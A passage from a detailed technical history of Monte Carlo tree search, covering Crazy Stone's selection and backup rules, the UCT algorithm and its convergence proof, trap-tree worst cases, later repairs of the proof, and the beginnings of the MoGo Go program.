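| Shape of the tree | Every branch reaches the horizon | Deeper where moves do well |
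| Beyond the stored tree | No separate playout | One playout to the end of the game |
| Returning to a state | Starts again from nothing | Adds to the existing statistics |
| Stopping early | Some actions at the root may be untried | Usable after a short time |

The order of work matters most when time is short. If AMS looks three decisions ahead with two actions and 32 samples per state, the first sample at the root uses 1,057 simulator calls, because the program must finish sampling the state it reaches before it tries the second action. With five decisions ahead, the first sample uses more than a million calls. If the program has to stop before then, it has no estimate for the second action. An MCTS program can try both actions in its first two simulations and then refine both estimates until time runs out.

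AMS also spends a full budget on every state it samples, even one reached through a poor action. UCB1 reduces the number of such states, but AMS cannot sample one briefly and return to it if the action's estimated value rises. In MCTS, a position may receive one playout at first and thousands later.

Hu suggested storing the values of states that the program is likely to meet again, which would avoid recalculating them but use more memory. The program would still take all of a state's allotted samples before moving on, whereas MCTS stores estimates that it updates each time it visits a state.

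In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, the paper that introduced UCT, Kocsis and Szepesvári made much the same comparison, which Fu quotes at length. They noted that AMS does not store its values and that its independent samples make the analysis "significantly easier". They added that UCT "degrades to this algorithm" when it is unlikely to meet the same state more than once. This is only loosely true, because if UCT never returned to a state below the root, it would have no statistics for choosing actions there, whereas AMS would still take N samples at each state.

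Fu's tutorial uses the vocabulary of MCTS to explain AMS, and treats an opponent's move as a chance event. The original AMS algorithm had a single decision-maker, no opponent trying to minimise the reward, and nothing like a playout. Fu, Qiu and Xu (2024), in *A Tutorial for Monte Carlo Tree Search in AI*, describe MCTS as simulating to the end of the game "without any branching", whereas AMS branches at every state until it reaches the horizon.

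Péret and Garcia (2004), in *On-Line Search for Solving Markov Decision Processes via Heuristic Sampling*, started from a policy that was already close to optimal and tried to improve its choice in the current state. Like Kearns and colleagues, they used a randomly sampled look-ahead tree, but they designed their search to have a good decision ready whenever it had to stop, which is called good "anytime" performance.

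## Crazy Stone: Coulom's tree search of 2006

According to ICGA Tournaments' *Crazy Stone*, Rémi Coulom, a researcher in Lille, began writing his Go program in July 2005. Less than a year later, it won the 9 by 9 tournament at the Computer Olympiad. Like Indigo, Crazy Stone evaluated positions by playouts and searched a tree. But it started every simulation at the root, grew the tree one game at a time, and never discarded a move for good. Coulom described the design in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* and thanked Bruno Bouzy and Guillaume Chaslot there for introducing him to Monte Carlo Go and for discussions that inspired much of the work.

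### How the tree grows

Crazy Stone stores only positions near the root, because storing every position from every random game would take too much memory and time. It starts with only the root. Whenever a game passes through a stored position that an earlier game has visited, the program also stores the position after the next move, if it isn't already stored.

The first game therefore leaves only the root in the tree. The second passes through the root, which now has one visit, so the program stores the position after that game's first move, say A. If the third game opens with B, the program stores the position after B. If the fourth opens with A again, it stores the position after A and White's reply. Each game adds at most one position, and the tree extends a line of play only if more games follow it.

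For every stored position, Crazy Stone records the number of games that passed through it, the sum of their scores and the sum of their squared scores, which give an average and a variance. It updates these after every game, so it can stop at any moment and play the move that looks best so far, whereas Bouzy's staged search produced new information only when it finished a stage.

At each position in the tree, Crazy Stone uses its ordinary playout rules until it has played as many games through that position as the board has points (81 on the small board). After that it favours moves with good results. Coulom found this threshold by experiment. On an empty board it amounts to an average of one game per legal move, so the program starts favouring some moves on very little evidence and needs a rule that accounts for the uncertainty.

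The playouts include some knowledge of captures. Each legal move starts with a weight of 1, and the program avoids filling its own eyes. A group with only one empty neighbouring point is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. Saving such a group usually adds 1,000 to a move's weight for each stone in it. Capturing an enemy group adds 10,000 per stone, and another 100,000 per stone if the capture rescues a group of the program's own. The program picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. If there are 50 legal moves and one captures a single stone, the program makes the capture 99.5% of the time. Coulom chose these weights arbitrarily and tried no others. On one processor, Crazy Stone ran about 17,000 playouts per second from the empty 9 by 9 board.

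### The urgency formula

Crazy Stone simulates each move roughly in proportion to the probability that it is better than the current best move. Let μ₀ be the estimated value of the best move and σ₀² the variance of that estimate, and let μᵢ and σᵢ² be the same quantities for another move i. The program gives move i an urgency of

exp( −2.4 (μ₀ − μᵢ) / √(2(σ₀² + σᵢ²)) ) + εᵢ

and chooses moves at random with probabilities proportional to their urgencies. The term εᵢ is a small floor.

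Suppose that two moves have estimated values of 4 and 2 points and that both estimates have a variance of 4. The square root is then 4, the exponent is −1.2, and the weaker move has an urgency of about 0.30. The best move's urgency is always 1 before the floor. If further games reduce both variances to 1, the exponent becomes −2.4 and the weaker move's urgency falls to about 0.09, although the gap is still 2 points. The table converts these urgencies into shares of the next simulations, ignoring the floor, and compares them with the probability that the weaker move is really the better one if the errors follow a normal distribution:

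| Variance of each estimate | Urgency of the weaker move | Share of simulations | Probability that it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 23% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 8% | 8% |

Coulom chose the constant 2.4 to closely approximate the normal distribution. The Maastricht group's method, Objective Monte Carlo, used the same probability.

Unlike UCB1, Crazy Stone picks moves at random, with probabilities that depend partly on how much each move's results vary. It soon rarely tries a poor move whose results are consistent, but keeps testing one whose results are erratic.

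The floor prevents any move's urgency from falling to zero. It is

εᵢ = (0.1 + 2⁻ⁱ + aᵢ) / N

where i is the move's rank, counting the best as 0, N is the number of moves, and aᵢ is 1 if the move puts an enemy group in atari and 0 otherwise. With 50 moves, a low-ranked quiet move has a floor of 0.002 and a low-ranked atari has 0.022, eleven times as much. Coulom arrived at this formula by studying Crazy Stone's tactical mistakes. An atari often forces the opponent to answer, and playouts may undervalue it because its benefit depends on a second move.

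For positions it has hardly visited, the program calculates the variance as if an extra game had ended 162 points away from the average, which is twice the number of points on the 9×9 board. A move with only a few games therefore counts as very uncertain. Coulom stopped reducing a position's uncertainty after 500 simulations because his tests showed that estimates continued to shift as the tree grew. He called this way of handling uncertainty "extremely primitive and inaccurate".

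### Coulom's doubts about bandits

Coulom had read the work on bandits, including AMS, but thought that bandit theory did not quite fit tree search. His main objection was that a move's average reward changes during the search. He also thought that bandit theory had the wrong goal, because a Go program, unlike a gambler, can try bad moves in simulation without hurting its result, as long as it plays a good move in the end.

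Coulom also considered discrete stochastic optimisation, the theory of choosing the best of several options from noisy trials. He suggested trying its methods at the root, where the program has to choose a move. Deeper in the tree, they can divide the simulations badly. If two moves have equally variable results, a formula by Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues gives them equal numbers of simulations, however far apart their averages are. That is the best way to find out which move is better, but inside the tree the program is trying to estimate the value of the position. This value depends mainly on the best move, so that move should get more of the simulations.

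These arguments do not show that a bandit rule would play worse, and Coulom reported no match between his formula and UCB1.

### What value should a position pass up?

After each game, the program has to revise the values of the positions higher in the tree. Averaging all of a position's games undervalues it, as tests of AMS on inventory problems had shown. Using the value of the best-looking move overvalues it, and Bouzy and Helmstetter had blamed this overvaluation for the poor results of their two-move search.

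Some earlier researchers had passed whole probability distributions up the tree instead of single values. Coulom rejected this approach because it requires some independence between the errors in different moves' estimates, and in Go a reply that refutes one move often refutes others.

Coulom instead tuned the backup formula by experiment. He took 1,500 random positions from Crazy Stone's self-play games, searched each with 524,288 simulations, and recorded the estimated value every time the number of simulations doubled. He then adjusted the formula so that the estimate after a given number of simulations came as close as possible to the estimate after twice as many. Because a new formula changes how the search behaves, he repeated the process several times.

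The table gives the typical (root mean square) error of each method in points, with the average error in brackets. A negative average means the method undervalued positions.

| Simulations | Average of all games | Highest-valued move | Most-simulated move | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.4 (−3.3) | 41.7 (+37.0) | 39.6 (+35.3) | 5.3 (−1.4) |
| 1,024 | 6.3 (−4.9) | 9.5 (+7.9) | 8.8 (+7.4) | 3.1 (+0.1) |
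| 8,192 | 2.2 (−0.6) | 2.8 (+1.5) | 2.4 (+1.1) | 1.9 (+0.3) |
| 65,536 | 2.0 (−0.5) | 1.8 (+0.2) | 1.9 (0.0) | 1.7 (0.0) |

With few simulations, taking the highest value works very badly on a board of only 81 points, but with 65,536 simulations it is slightly better than averaging. A program needs a method that works in both cases, because the root may receive tens of thousands of simulations while most positions in the tree receive far fewer.

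Coulom's solution, the "Mix" operator, is a weighted average of the position's overall average and the value of its leading move. The leading move's weight is the number of games it has had. On the small board, the overall average has a weight of 162 until the position has had 1,296 games, and one-eighth of the position's total games after that. For example, if a position averages +3 and its leading move is worth +8 and has had 20 of the 100 games, the position is worth (20 × 8 + 162 × 3) / 182, or about 3.5. If the leading move has had 400 of 1,000 games, the value rises to about 6.6.

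The leading move is normally the one with the highest value. If a lower-valued move has had more games, Mix uses that move instead, as long as its value is above the position's average. This prevents a move with a few lucky results from determining the value of the position.

Mix had the smallest typical error at every number of simulations, but the test was biased towards it. Coulom had no independent record of the true values, so he judged all four methods against the Mix estimate after twice as many simulations. He also measured accuracy rather than playing strength, and did not report matches between versions of Crazy Stone with different backup rules.

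### Matches against Indigo and GNU Go

Coulom tested the whole program in 9 by 9 matches of 100 games each:

| Player | Opponent | Minutes per game for the player | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Indigo | 5 | 61% |
| Indigo | GNU Go | 8 | 28% |
| Crazy Stone | GNU Go | 4 | 25% |
| Crazy Stone | GNU Go | 8 | 32% |
| Crazy Stone | GNU Go | 16 | 36% |

Indigo had 8 minutes against Crazy Stone's 5, so the 61% is a good result for the new search. But Indigo used Go knowledge to select candidate moves and used patterns to guide its playouts, while Crazy Stone probably handled urgent captures better. Coulom acknowledged that these differences made it hard to draw firm conclusions, though he still considered the match a "rather convincing indication" that his search was better. He thought Indigo's pruning caused tactical errors that Crazy Stone exploited.

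The Indigo result is also less certain than Coulom reported. He labelled his margin of 4.9 percentage points a 95% confidence interval, but it is the standard error for 100 games. The 95% interval is about twice as wide, from 51% to 71%. Against GNU Go, with 8 minutes each, Crazy Stone and Indigo did about equally well, winning 32% and 28% of their games.

Crazy Stone lost to GNU Go mostly through long tactical sequences that GNU Go calculated easily. One example is the ladder, a chase across the board in which the fleeing group is always one move from capture. When Crazy Stone won, it did so by evaluating the whole board better.

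More time seemed to help Crazy Stone. The increase from 25% to 36% is less than two standard errors, but the average loss also fell, from 10.7 points in the 4-minute match (remi-coulom.fr, *Crazy Stone:0003-11*, 2006) to 4.2 in the 16-minute match (log on remi-coulom.fr). In the longest match, Crazy Stone used about 880 seconds of processor time per game and GNU Go about 22.

### Tournaments and the full board

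Crazy Stone's first tournament successes came on KGS, an online Go server where programs competed every month. It won the formal division of the tenth tournament, played on the 9 by 9 board, ahead of eight other programs including GNU Go. Coulom called the result spectacular but thought luck had probably played a large part, since there were only six rounds.

At the Computer Olympiad in Turin in May and June 2006, Crazy Stone finished first of eleven programs on the small board with 17 points out of 20, according to the standings in the Chessprogramming wiki's *11th Computer Olympiad*. Aya and Go Intellect had 16 each and GNU Go had 15. On the full board, Crazy Stone scored 2 out of 10 and finished fifth of six. GNU Go won that tournament and beat Crazy Stone twice, as Tromp (2006) confirms in *Re*, a message to GNU Go's developers.

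The program that competed in Turin differed slightly from the one in the January matches. In a Wired News interview reposted on the blog Isegoria, Coulom said that it ran on four processors and played about 50,000 random games per second. According to Cazenave, in *Playing the Right Atari*, it also counted wins instead of points. In the *Sixteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2006), that July, Crazy Stone went undefeated through eight rounds on the small board and beat Aya three times, by ½, 3½ and ½ points. According to the organiser's report on the *Eighteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2006), Monte Carlo programs win by narrow margins because, once they rate a win as certain, they choose moves without regard to how many points they give away.

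That September tournament used the full board, and Crazy Stone came fifth of seven in the formal division. It also played in the open division as StoneCrazy and won all four of its games, against opponents that included WeakBot50k and IdiotBot.

Coulom wrote in his paper that a global tree search "does not seem reasonable" for 19 by 19 Go, and suggested searching over tactical goals instead of individual moves. The full board has 361 points, so the program has to spread its simulations over so many moves that the tree remains shallow.

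He later found a way round this. Coulom, in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007), described how Crazy Stone learned from 652 human games which kinds of move strong players prefer. It used these patterns to make playouts more realistic and to restrict the tree to promising moves at first, a technique called progressive widening. At each position the program considers the move that the patterns rate highest, adds the second after 40 simulations, the third after 96, the tenth after about 2,000 and the twentieth after about 60,000. No move is excluded permanently, but an unlikely one has to wait. The results against GNU Go were:

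| Version of Crazy Stone | 9 by 9, 1.5 minutes | 19 by 19, 32 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No patterns | 38.2% | 0% |
| Patterns in playouts | 68.2% | 0% |
| Patterns in playouts and progressive widening | 90.6% | 37.5% |

With 128 minutes per game, the full version won 57.1% of its games on the large board. With better playouts alone, the program won none of its 192 games there. The number of moves in the tree was therefore a serious obstacle, as Coulom had suspected, but he was wrong to think that a global search could not overcome it.

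### The switch to UCT

By then Coulom had given up his own selection rule. Cazenave had already mentioned in the ICGA Journal's 2006 volume that recent versions of Crazy Stone used UCT. Coulom's slides for a November 2007 talk in Japan, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* (Coulom, 2007), describe the program entirely in terms of UCT. It applies UCB1 at every position visited more than a set number of times, and an adjustable constant in the bonus controls how much the program explores. The slides also specify "No min-max backup", meaning that each position passes up the average outcome of its games. Coulom had therefore dropped Mix as well as the urgency formula, but kept the visit threshold and the tree that grows best-first.

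The program that won the gold medal in Turin seems to have used the older method, although the slides list the medal after this description of UCT. The program's description, submitted to ICGA Tournaments for the 2006 Olympiad, refers readers to Coulom's conference paper for the algorithm.

Cazenave provides some evidence that the new approach was stronger. He rebuilt Crazy Stone with its original playout rules and the Mix operator, but used UCT to select moves and counted wins instead of points. With 100,000 random games per move, his program won 52% of 100 games against GNU Go. Coulom's version had won 36% in the 16-minute match, where it was fast enough to play more than 350,000 random games per move. Because Cazenave changed both the selection rule and the scoring, the comparison does not show how much UCT contributed.

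The slides do not explain why Coulom changed his mind, but they do mention a proof that UCT's estimates converge to the minimax value. This proof answers his objection that bandit theory assumes fixed payoffs. His earlier measurements had favoured Mix over plain averaging, but he had measured in points, and the program now counted wins.

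## UCT: the algorithm of Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006

Coulom's main objection to bandit rules was that a move's average result changes during the search. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in Budapest, addressed this problem in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, presented at the 2006 European Conference on Machine Learning. They wrote about planning in general, proving a theorem about Markov decision processes and running experiments on artificial game trees and a sailing problem. They mentioned Go as a recent success of Monte Carlo search but did not test a Go program.

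### A planner built from episodes

Kocsis and Szepesvári wanted a planner that seldom errs when it has to stop early and that finds the best action if it has enough time. Sparse sampling builds its tree level by level to a fixed depth. Their planner instead builds the tree from episodes, which are simulated paths starting at the current state:

1. Choose an action and ask the simulator for a reward and a next state.
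2. Continue from there until the episode reaches a terminal state or a leaf, where an evaluation function estimates the remaining reward.
3. Go back along the path. At each state, add the total reward from that point on to the average of the chosen action, and increase its visit count by one.
4. Start again from the current state. When time runs out, return the action with the highest average.

This scheme is more general than Crazy Stone's. The evaluation in step 2 can be a random playout or a formula, and an episode can add more than one state to the tree. An episode may stop at a fixed depth. In their experiments, Kocsis and Szepesvári stopped it at each state with a probability inversely proportional to the number of visits to that state, so the search went deeper along paths it had already explored.

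A planner that picks actions uniformly at random is doing plain Monte Carlo planning. Choosing actions selectively helps because the reductions in work multiply with depth. A planner that could ignore half the actions at every state would cut the work of a 20-step search by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

### A bandit at every node

UCT makes this choice by treating every state in the tree as a separate bandit problem. The actions are the slot machines, and the payoff of an action is the total reward that follows it in the episode. At each state, UCT picks the action with the highest average payoff plus a UCB1-style bonus. In a two-player game, it negates the averages at the opponent's positions, so that each side looks for its own best move.

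The difficulty is that these payoffs change during the search. In the small game tree at the start of this history, Black's move A averages +1 under random play but is worth −2 against White's best reply. Early in the search, UCT tries the options about equally often, so the results of A average about +1. As UCT finds the best replies, the results move towards −2, but the early ones remain in the average. If the first 20 games through A average +1 and all later ones give −2, the average is −1.4 after 100 games and −1.94 after 1,000.

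Kocsis and Szepesvári therefore replaced UCB1's bonus, √(2 ln t / s), with

2Cp √(ln t / s)

where t is the number of visits to the state, s is the number of times UCT has chosen the action there, and Cp is a constant large enough to allow for the drift. With Cp = 1/√2, this is the original UCB1 bonus.

### The convergence theorem

The main result, Theorem 6, concerns an MDP with D decisions, K actions in each state and rewards between 0 and 1. The total reward can be as large as D, so the theorem multiplies UCB1's bonus by D. If X̄ₙ is the average total reward of n episodes and V* is the true value of the starting state, then

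|E[X̄ₙ] − V*| = O(log n / n)

and the probability that UCT recommends a wrong action at the root falls to zero at a polynomial rate, meaning at least as fast as 1/nᵃ for some positive a. In plain words, the average that UCT reports approaches the value of perfect play, and UCT almost certainly picks the right action if it runs for long enough.

The proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree:

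1. With one decision left, the payoffs do not drift, and the ordinary UCB1 analysis applies.
2. Suppose that the states one level down send up payoffs with two properties: their average converges, and it rarely strays from its limit by more than the bonus.
3. UCT then picks inferior actions at the state above only rarely, so nearly all episodes go to the best action and the state's own average converges to that action's value.
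4. If that average also rarely strays, the state has both properties, and the argument can move up another level.

For step 3, Kocsis and Szepesvári extended the bound of Auer and colleagues to drifting payoffs. The expected number of times UCT picks an action whose value is Δ below the best is at most

16 Cp² ln n / (Δ/2)² + 2N₀ + π²/3

With Cp = 1/√2, the first term is 32 ln n / Δ², four times the corresponding term for UCB1. The second term accounts for drift. N₀ is the number of visits after which the remaining drift is small compared with the bonus. The theorem requires N₀ to be finite but gives no bound on its size, which can be enormous.

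The polynomial rate is also a weak guarantee. The exponent a is (ρ/2)(Δ/36)², where Δ is now the gap between the two best actions and ρ is an unspecified constant. If ρ is 1 and the gap is 0.1, the exponent is about 1/260,000. The theorem therefore describes only what happens eventually and is no use for choosing the number of simulations.

The conference paper omits most of the proofs for lack of space. They are in a companion report, *Improved Monte-Carlo Search*, by Kocsis, Szepesvári and Jan Willemson.

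### Random game trees and a sailing boat

The first experiments used P-games, artificial two-player games in which every move has a hidden random value. The first player's moves are worth between 0 and 127 and the second player's between −127 and 0. The first player wins if the sum of the values is positive and loses if it is negative. Kocsis and Szepesvári compared UCT with alpha-beta, plain Monte Carlo, and a version of Monte Carlo that passes minimax values up the tree. They used trees with 2 moves per position and a depth of 20, which have about a million endings, and trees with 8 moves per position and a depth of 8, which have about 17 million. Each data point is an average over 200 trees with 200 runs per tree.

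UCT's error rate fell to zero after it had examined about as many endings as alpha-beta needed, and UCT could stop sooner where a small error rate was acceptable. Plain Monte Carlo levelled off at a substantial error rate because it never stops averaging over bad replies. Monte Carlo with minimax values did even worse over the range Kocsis and Szepesvári tested, although it would eventually find the right move. The number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves per position and D is the depth of the tree, so adding two levels to a binary tree doubled the work instead of quadrupling it. Alpha-beta's work grows at the same rate in its best case.

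These runs did not use the bonus in the theorem. Because values converge faster in deterministic games, Kocsis and Szepesvári used

(ln t / s)^((D+d)/(2D+d))

where d is the depth of the position and D is now the estimated number of moves left. In a 20-move game, the exponent rises from 1/2 at the root to nearly 1 at the last move. For a position with 100 visits and a move with 20, the bonus is 0.48 at the root, 0.38 halfway down and 0.25 just before the end, while UCB1's bonus would be 0.68 everywhere. The experiments therefore show that a tuned relative of the algorithm works well. P-games also suit a method based on averages, since a good move adds to the sum in every ending below it and so raises the win rate even under random play.

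In the sailing problem, a boat has to cross a grid as quickly as possible while the wind keeps changing. The largest grid tested, 40 by 40, has 38,400 states, because each state includes the wind and the boat's tack as well as its position. Kocsis and Szepesvári counted the simulator calls each method needed to bring its average error below 0.1. UCT needed far fewer than ARTDP, a form of real-time dynamic programming, or the method of Péret and Garcia, and could handle much larger grids than they could. Kocsis and Szepesvári also tried Boltzmann exploration, which picks actions at random but favours those with good averages, and found it significantly weaker than UCT.

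In this test, UCT had considerable help from the evaluation function it used at the end of each episode, which gave the true value of each state changed at random by up to 10%. The theorem also did not cover problems of this type, where the number of steps has no fixed limit.

### A trap tree

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, soon showed how badly UCT can do when averages are misleading. Their example is a chain of decisions. At each step the program can stop and collect a reward, or go on. The reward for stopping falls at every step, but going on to the very end pays the maximum of 1. With four steps, UCB1's standard bonus and a program that tries "stop" first at every new state, the search goes as follows:

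| Ending | Reward | Visits in the first 36 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0.75 | 26 |
| Stop after one step | 0.50 | 6 |
| Stop after two steps | 0.25 | 2 |
| Stop after three steps | 0 | 1 |
| Go on to the end | 1 | 1 |

In an example with five possible endings, UCT first finds the best one on its 36th attempt, because every earlier result favors stopping sooner. Trying each ending once would take five attempts.

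Thirty-six simulations cost almost nothing, but the delay grows explosively with the length of the chain, D. Consider the moment when UCT first reaches the end. At every state along the way, it has just chosen to go on, although the best result it has ever had from doing so is at least 1/D worse than the reward for stopping. The bonus must make up this difference. If UCT has visited the state m times and gone on k times, then

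√(2 ln m / k) ≥ 1/D, and therefore m ≥ exp(k / 2D²)

The same holds one step closer to the start, with m in place of k, so the exponentials are nested. Coquelin and Munos also tried a larger bonus, √(√t / s), which gives m ≥ k²/D⁴ and therefore repeated squaring instead of repeated exponentials.

However, their induction mistakenly let the powers of D in the denominator grow too slowly from level to level. With the correct powers, their starting values give no useful bound. Orseau and Munos repaired the argument in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024). Near the end of the chain, they used the simpler fact that each state needs at least twice as many visits as the next one, and they applied the stronger inequality only once the counts were large enough. They also extended the result to the rule used by AlphaGo and its successors, whose bonus is proportional to √t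 / (s + 1) times a probability from a neural network.

The table shows the minimum number of simulations implied by applying their inequalities level by level. The figures for AlphaGo's rule assume that the network assigns both moves equal probability and that the bonus is 2√t / (s + 1).

| Steps in the chain | Endings in a full binary tree | UCT | Bonus √(√t / s) | AlphaGo's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
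| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 460 million | 16,384 | 465 million |
| 16 | 65,536 | 10^7,537 | 32,768 | 4.4 trillion |
| 20 | 1 million | over 10^(10^11) | 524,288 | 10^107 |
| 25 | 34 million | larger still | 2.8 trillion | 10^2,114 |

Orseau and Munos give examples that are larger than their formulas support. For the bonus √(√t / s) and 25 steps, they give 2^1024, but the formula yields 2^16. The conclusion still holds, because even 2.8 trillion is about 80,000 times the number of endings an exhaustive search would have to examine.

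UCT fails here because its score is no longer an upper bound on a move's value. Suppose that stopping in a long chain gives a reward of 0.75, and that after 10,000 simulations UCT has continued 200 times, with an average reward of 0.5. The bonus for continuing is 0.30, so continuing scores 0.80, although its true value is 1. If the rewards were independent draws from a fixed distribution, UCB1's guarantee would limit the chance of such an error to 1 in 10¹⁶, but in the chain such errors are normal.

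The chain is a worst case, built to make every early result misleading. Orseau and Munos note that a program could avoid the problem in a deterministic tree by never visiting an ending twice, so they assume that the tree continues forever below each ending. Real games contain milder traps of this kind, such as the ladders in Go that gave Crazy Stone trouble.

Coquelin and Munos proposed safer rules, but these have drawbacks. One multiplies the bonus by a factor that grows exponentially with the remaining depth, and for the first move in a 20-level tree this factor is about 32 million. The program would then divide its simulations almost equally between two moves for a very long time, even if every ending under one was worth 1 and every ending under the other was worth 0. Another rule, Flat-UCB, treats each ending as a slot machine, so it needs more simulations as the number of endings grows.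 Their preferred method can abandon poor branches early because it assumes that endings in the same branch have similar values, but the trap tree violates this assumption.

### The gap in the proof

UCT's slow worst cases are compatible with Theorem 6, which guarantees only eventual success. But the proof has a gap in the step where a state's average must stay close to its expected value. Kocsis and Szepesvári claimed that the chance of the average straying by a given amount falls exponentially with the number of visits. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, traced the argument to a lemma in the companion report. The lemma requires a form of independence that UCT's results lack, because each choice depends on earlier outcomes. They cite Szepesvári himself for the point that the proof is incomplete.

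A better proof of the 2006 claim is probably impossible, because Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári showed in 2009 that UCB1's results concentrate only polynomially, even in an ordinary bandit problem. Suppose one machine always pays 0.5 and another pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. If the better machine keeps losing, UCB1 will try it only about 110 times in a million plays. The chance that it loses all 110 is 10⁻¹¹⁰, and the average over the million plays is then about 0.5 instead of 0.9. This chance is far larger than the 2006 bound, which is about 10⁻⁴²⁹.

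Such rare events matter to the proof because a state's parent may have far more visits than the state itself. The proof needs the chance that a child's average lies outside the bonus to be at most 1/t⁴, however large t becomes. The logarithmic bonus grows so slowly with t that this is true only if large errors are exponentially rare. Shah and colleagues therefore used a bonus proportional to

t^(1/4) / s^(1/2)

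which grows fast enough for polynomially rare errors. With s = 100, increasing t from 10,000 to 100 million raises UCB1's bonus from 0.43 to 0.61, but raises this one from 1 to 10, before any constant factor. A program with the new bonus returns to neglected moves much sooner.

With this change, Shah and colleagues proved that the expected error at the root is at most

γ^H ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2))

where H is the depth of the tree, γ is the discount on later rewards and ε₀ is the largest error of the evaluation function at the leaves. The second term shrinks more slowly than in the original theorem. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 divides it by 10, whereas log n / n falls by a factor of 50.

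The repaired bonus has the same form as the √(√t / s) that Coquelin and Munos tried in 2007, so it still performs very poorly in the trap tree. This is consistent with the new theorem, because the theorem's constants also depend on depth. One parameter in the bonus more than quadruples with each level and exceeds 600,000 in a tree ten levels deep.

The gap also does not show that UCT fails to converge with its original bonus. The bonus of a neglected move keeps growing, so UCT keeps returning to every move. In *Agent-UCT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a guarantee for a logarithmic bonus in finite trees where each ending always gives the same reward. They showed that the total loss over T simulations grows at most in proportion to log T, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. Their algorithm also subtracts a penalty for resource-intensive evaluations, but the theorem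 still holds when the penalty is zero, which leaves ordinary UCT. They warn that the constants can grow severely with the depth of the tree. The result does not cover random rewards, such as those a Go program gets from random playouts.

Kocsis and Szepesvári designed UCT for MDPs with chance, but Shah and colleagues assumed that each action leads to one definite next state. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues extended the repaired proof to random transitions with fixed probabilities in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025). Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues adapted the proof to a planner that avoids risk as well as minimising expected cost in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026). *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses the same level-by-level induction for continuous problems and obtains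 an error of order n^(−ζ), with ζ below 1/2.

These papers all kept the central idea of 2006, which was to treat each node as a bandit problem whose payoffs drift, and replaced the faulty step in the proof. Others still rely on the original proof. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), for instance, uses it to prove that its own planner converges. The proof for AMS doesn't have this gap because the payoffs in AMS never drift.

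### UCB1 and the choice of a single move

Coulom had already raised a different criticism, that UCB1 minimises cumulative regret (the total loss over all plays), whereas a game program should minimise simple regret (how much worse its final choice is than the best move). *To UCT, or not to UCT?* (Domshlak and Feldman, 2013) developed this point into a case against UCT.

For example, with two moves that win 55% and 45% of playouts, equal sampling gives each move 5,000 of 10,000 playouts, and the standard error of the difference between their averages is 1 percentage point, a tenth of the true gap. UCB1 gives the weaker move only about 880 playouts, which raises the standard error to 1.8 points. With a million playouts, the standard error falls to 0.1 points under equal sampling but only to 1 point under UCB1, which still gives the weaker move only about 2,500 playouts. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz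 proved more generally in 2011 that UCB1's simple regret falls only polynomially with the number of plays, whereas other rules can make it fall exponentially.

Equal sampling at every position would not work in a tree, because a position's average would include too many bad replies. Domshlak and Feldman's algorithm, BRUE, separates exploring actions from estimating their values. In each simulation it chooses actions at random down to a depth that changes from one simulation to the next, then chooses the actions that look best. It updates only the estimate for the action at the switching point, so the random choices above do not distort any estimate. BRUE's simple regret falls exponentially with the number of simulations. Its bounds become meaningful after a number of simulations that is exponential in the depth, while UCT may need a number that is a tower of exponentials.

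Domshlak and Feldman also repeated the sailing test on 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 grids, but without the nearly correct evaluation function that UCT had used in 2006. UCT did no better than flat Monte Carlo, which builds no tree. BRUE eventually overtook UCT, although UCT sometimes found a reasonable action sooner. BRUE_IC, an extended version of BRUE, did better than UCT from the start. It also came first in all five planning-competition problems they tried, where UCT and flat Monte Carlo had about the same overall score.

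These results weaken the claim that UCT is the best general-purpose planner, but they provide less evidence about Go. The competition problems allowed an average of five seconds of planning per decision and had so many actions that no method could search deeply, which limited the benefit of a selective tree. Domshlak and Feldman acknowledged that UCT has the practical advantage of converging whatever the value of its exploration constant, but they cited work on a real-time strategy game in which no single constant performed well throughout, even after extensive tuning. They also observed that the most successful UCT programs all relied on additional heuristics.

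## MoGo: the two 2006 designs combined, and Go programs up to 2015

The algorithm now taught as Monte Carlo tree search took shape in MoGo, a Go program that combined UCT's selection rule with Crazy Stone's way of growing a tree. According to computer-go.info, MoGo began during Yizao Wang's internship at INRIA, the French computer science institute, and the École Polytechnique, where Wang worked with Sylvain Gelly, Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud. LRI's *MoGo* (2006), a page from Gelly and Teytaud's laboratory, lists a fifth contributor, Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin, who published the trap tree with Munos in 2007.

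MoGo was already using UCT when it first competed in July 2006, two months before Kocsis and Szepesvári presented the algorithm at their conference. The slides of a December talk, *MoGo* (Gelly, Wang and colleagues, 2006), date the first use of UCT in a Go program to that July, and Gelly later wrote that MoGo had used it since its first version on the public Go server. It is unclear how the team knew of UCT so early, but they most likely had an advance copy of the conference paper, since they also cited an unpublished working paper by Kocsis, Szepesvári and Willemson.

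MoGo's debut was unimpressive. According to the *Sixteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* report, it lost its first game to antbot9x9 by 4½ points. In the second round it lost to Crazy Stone. Both programs passed while there were still moves worth making, then disagreed about whether a large group was alive, so the organiser had to count the board by hand to determine that Crazy Stone had won.

### Crazy Stone's tree with UCT's selection rule

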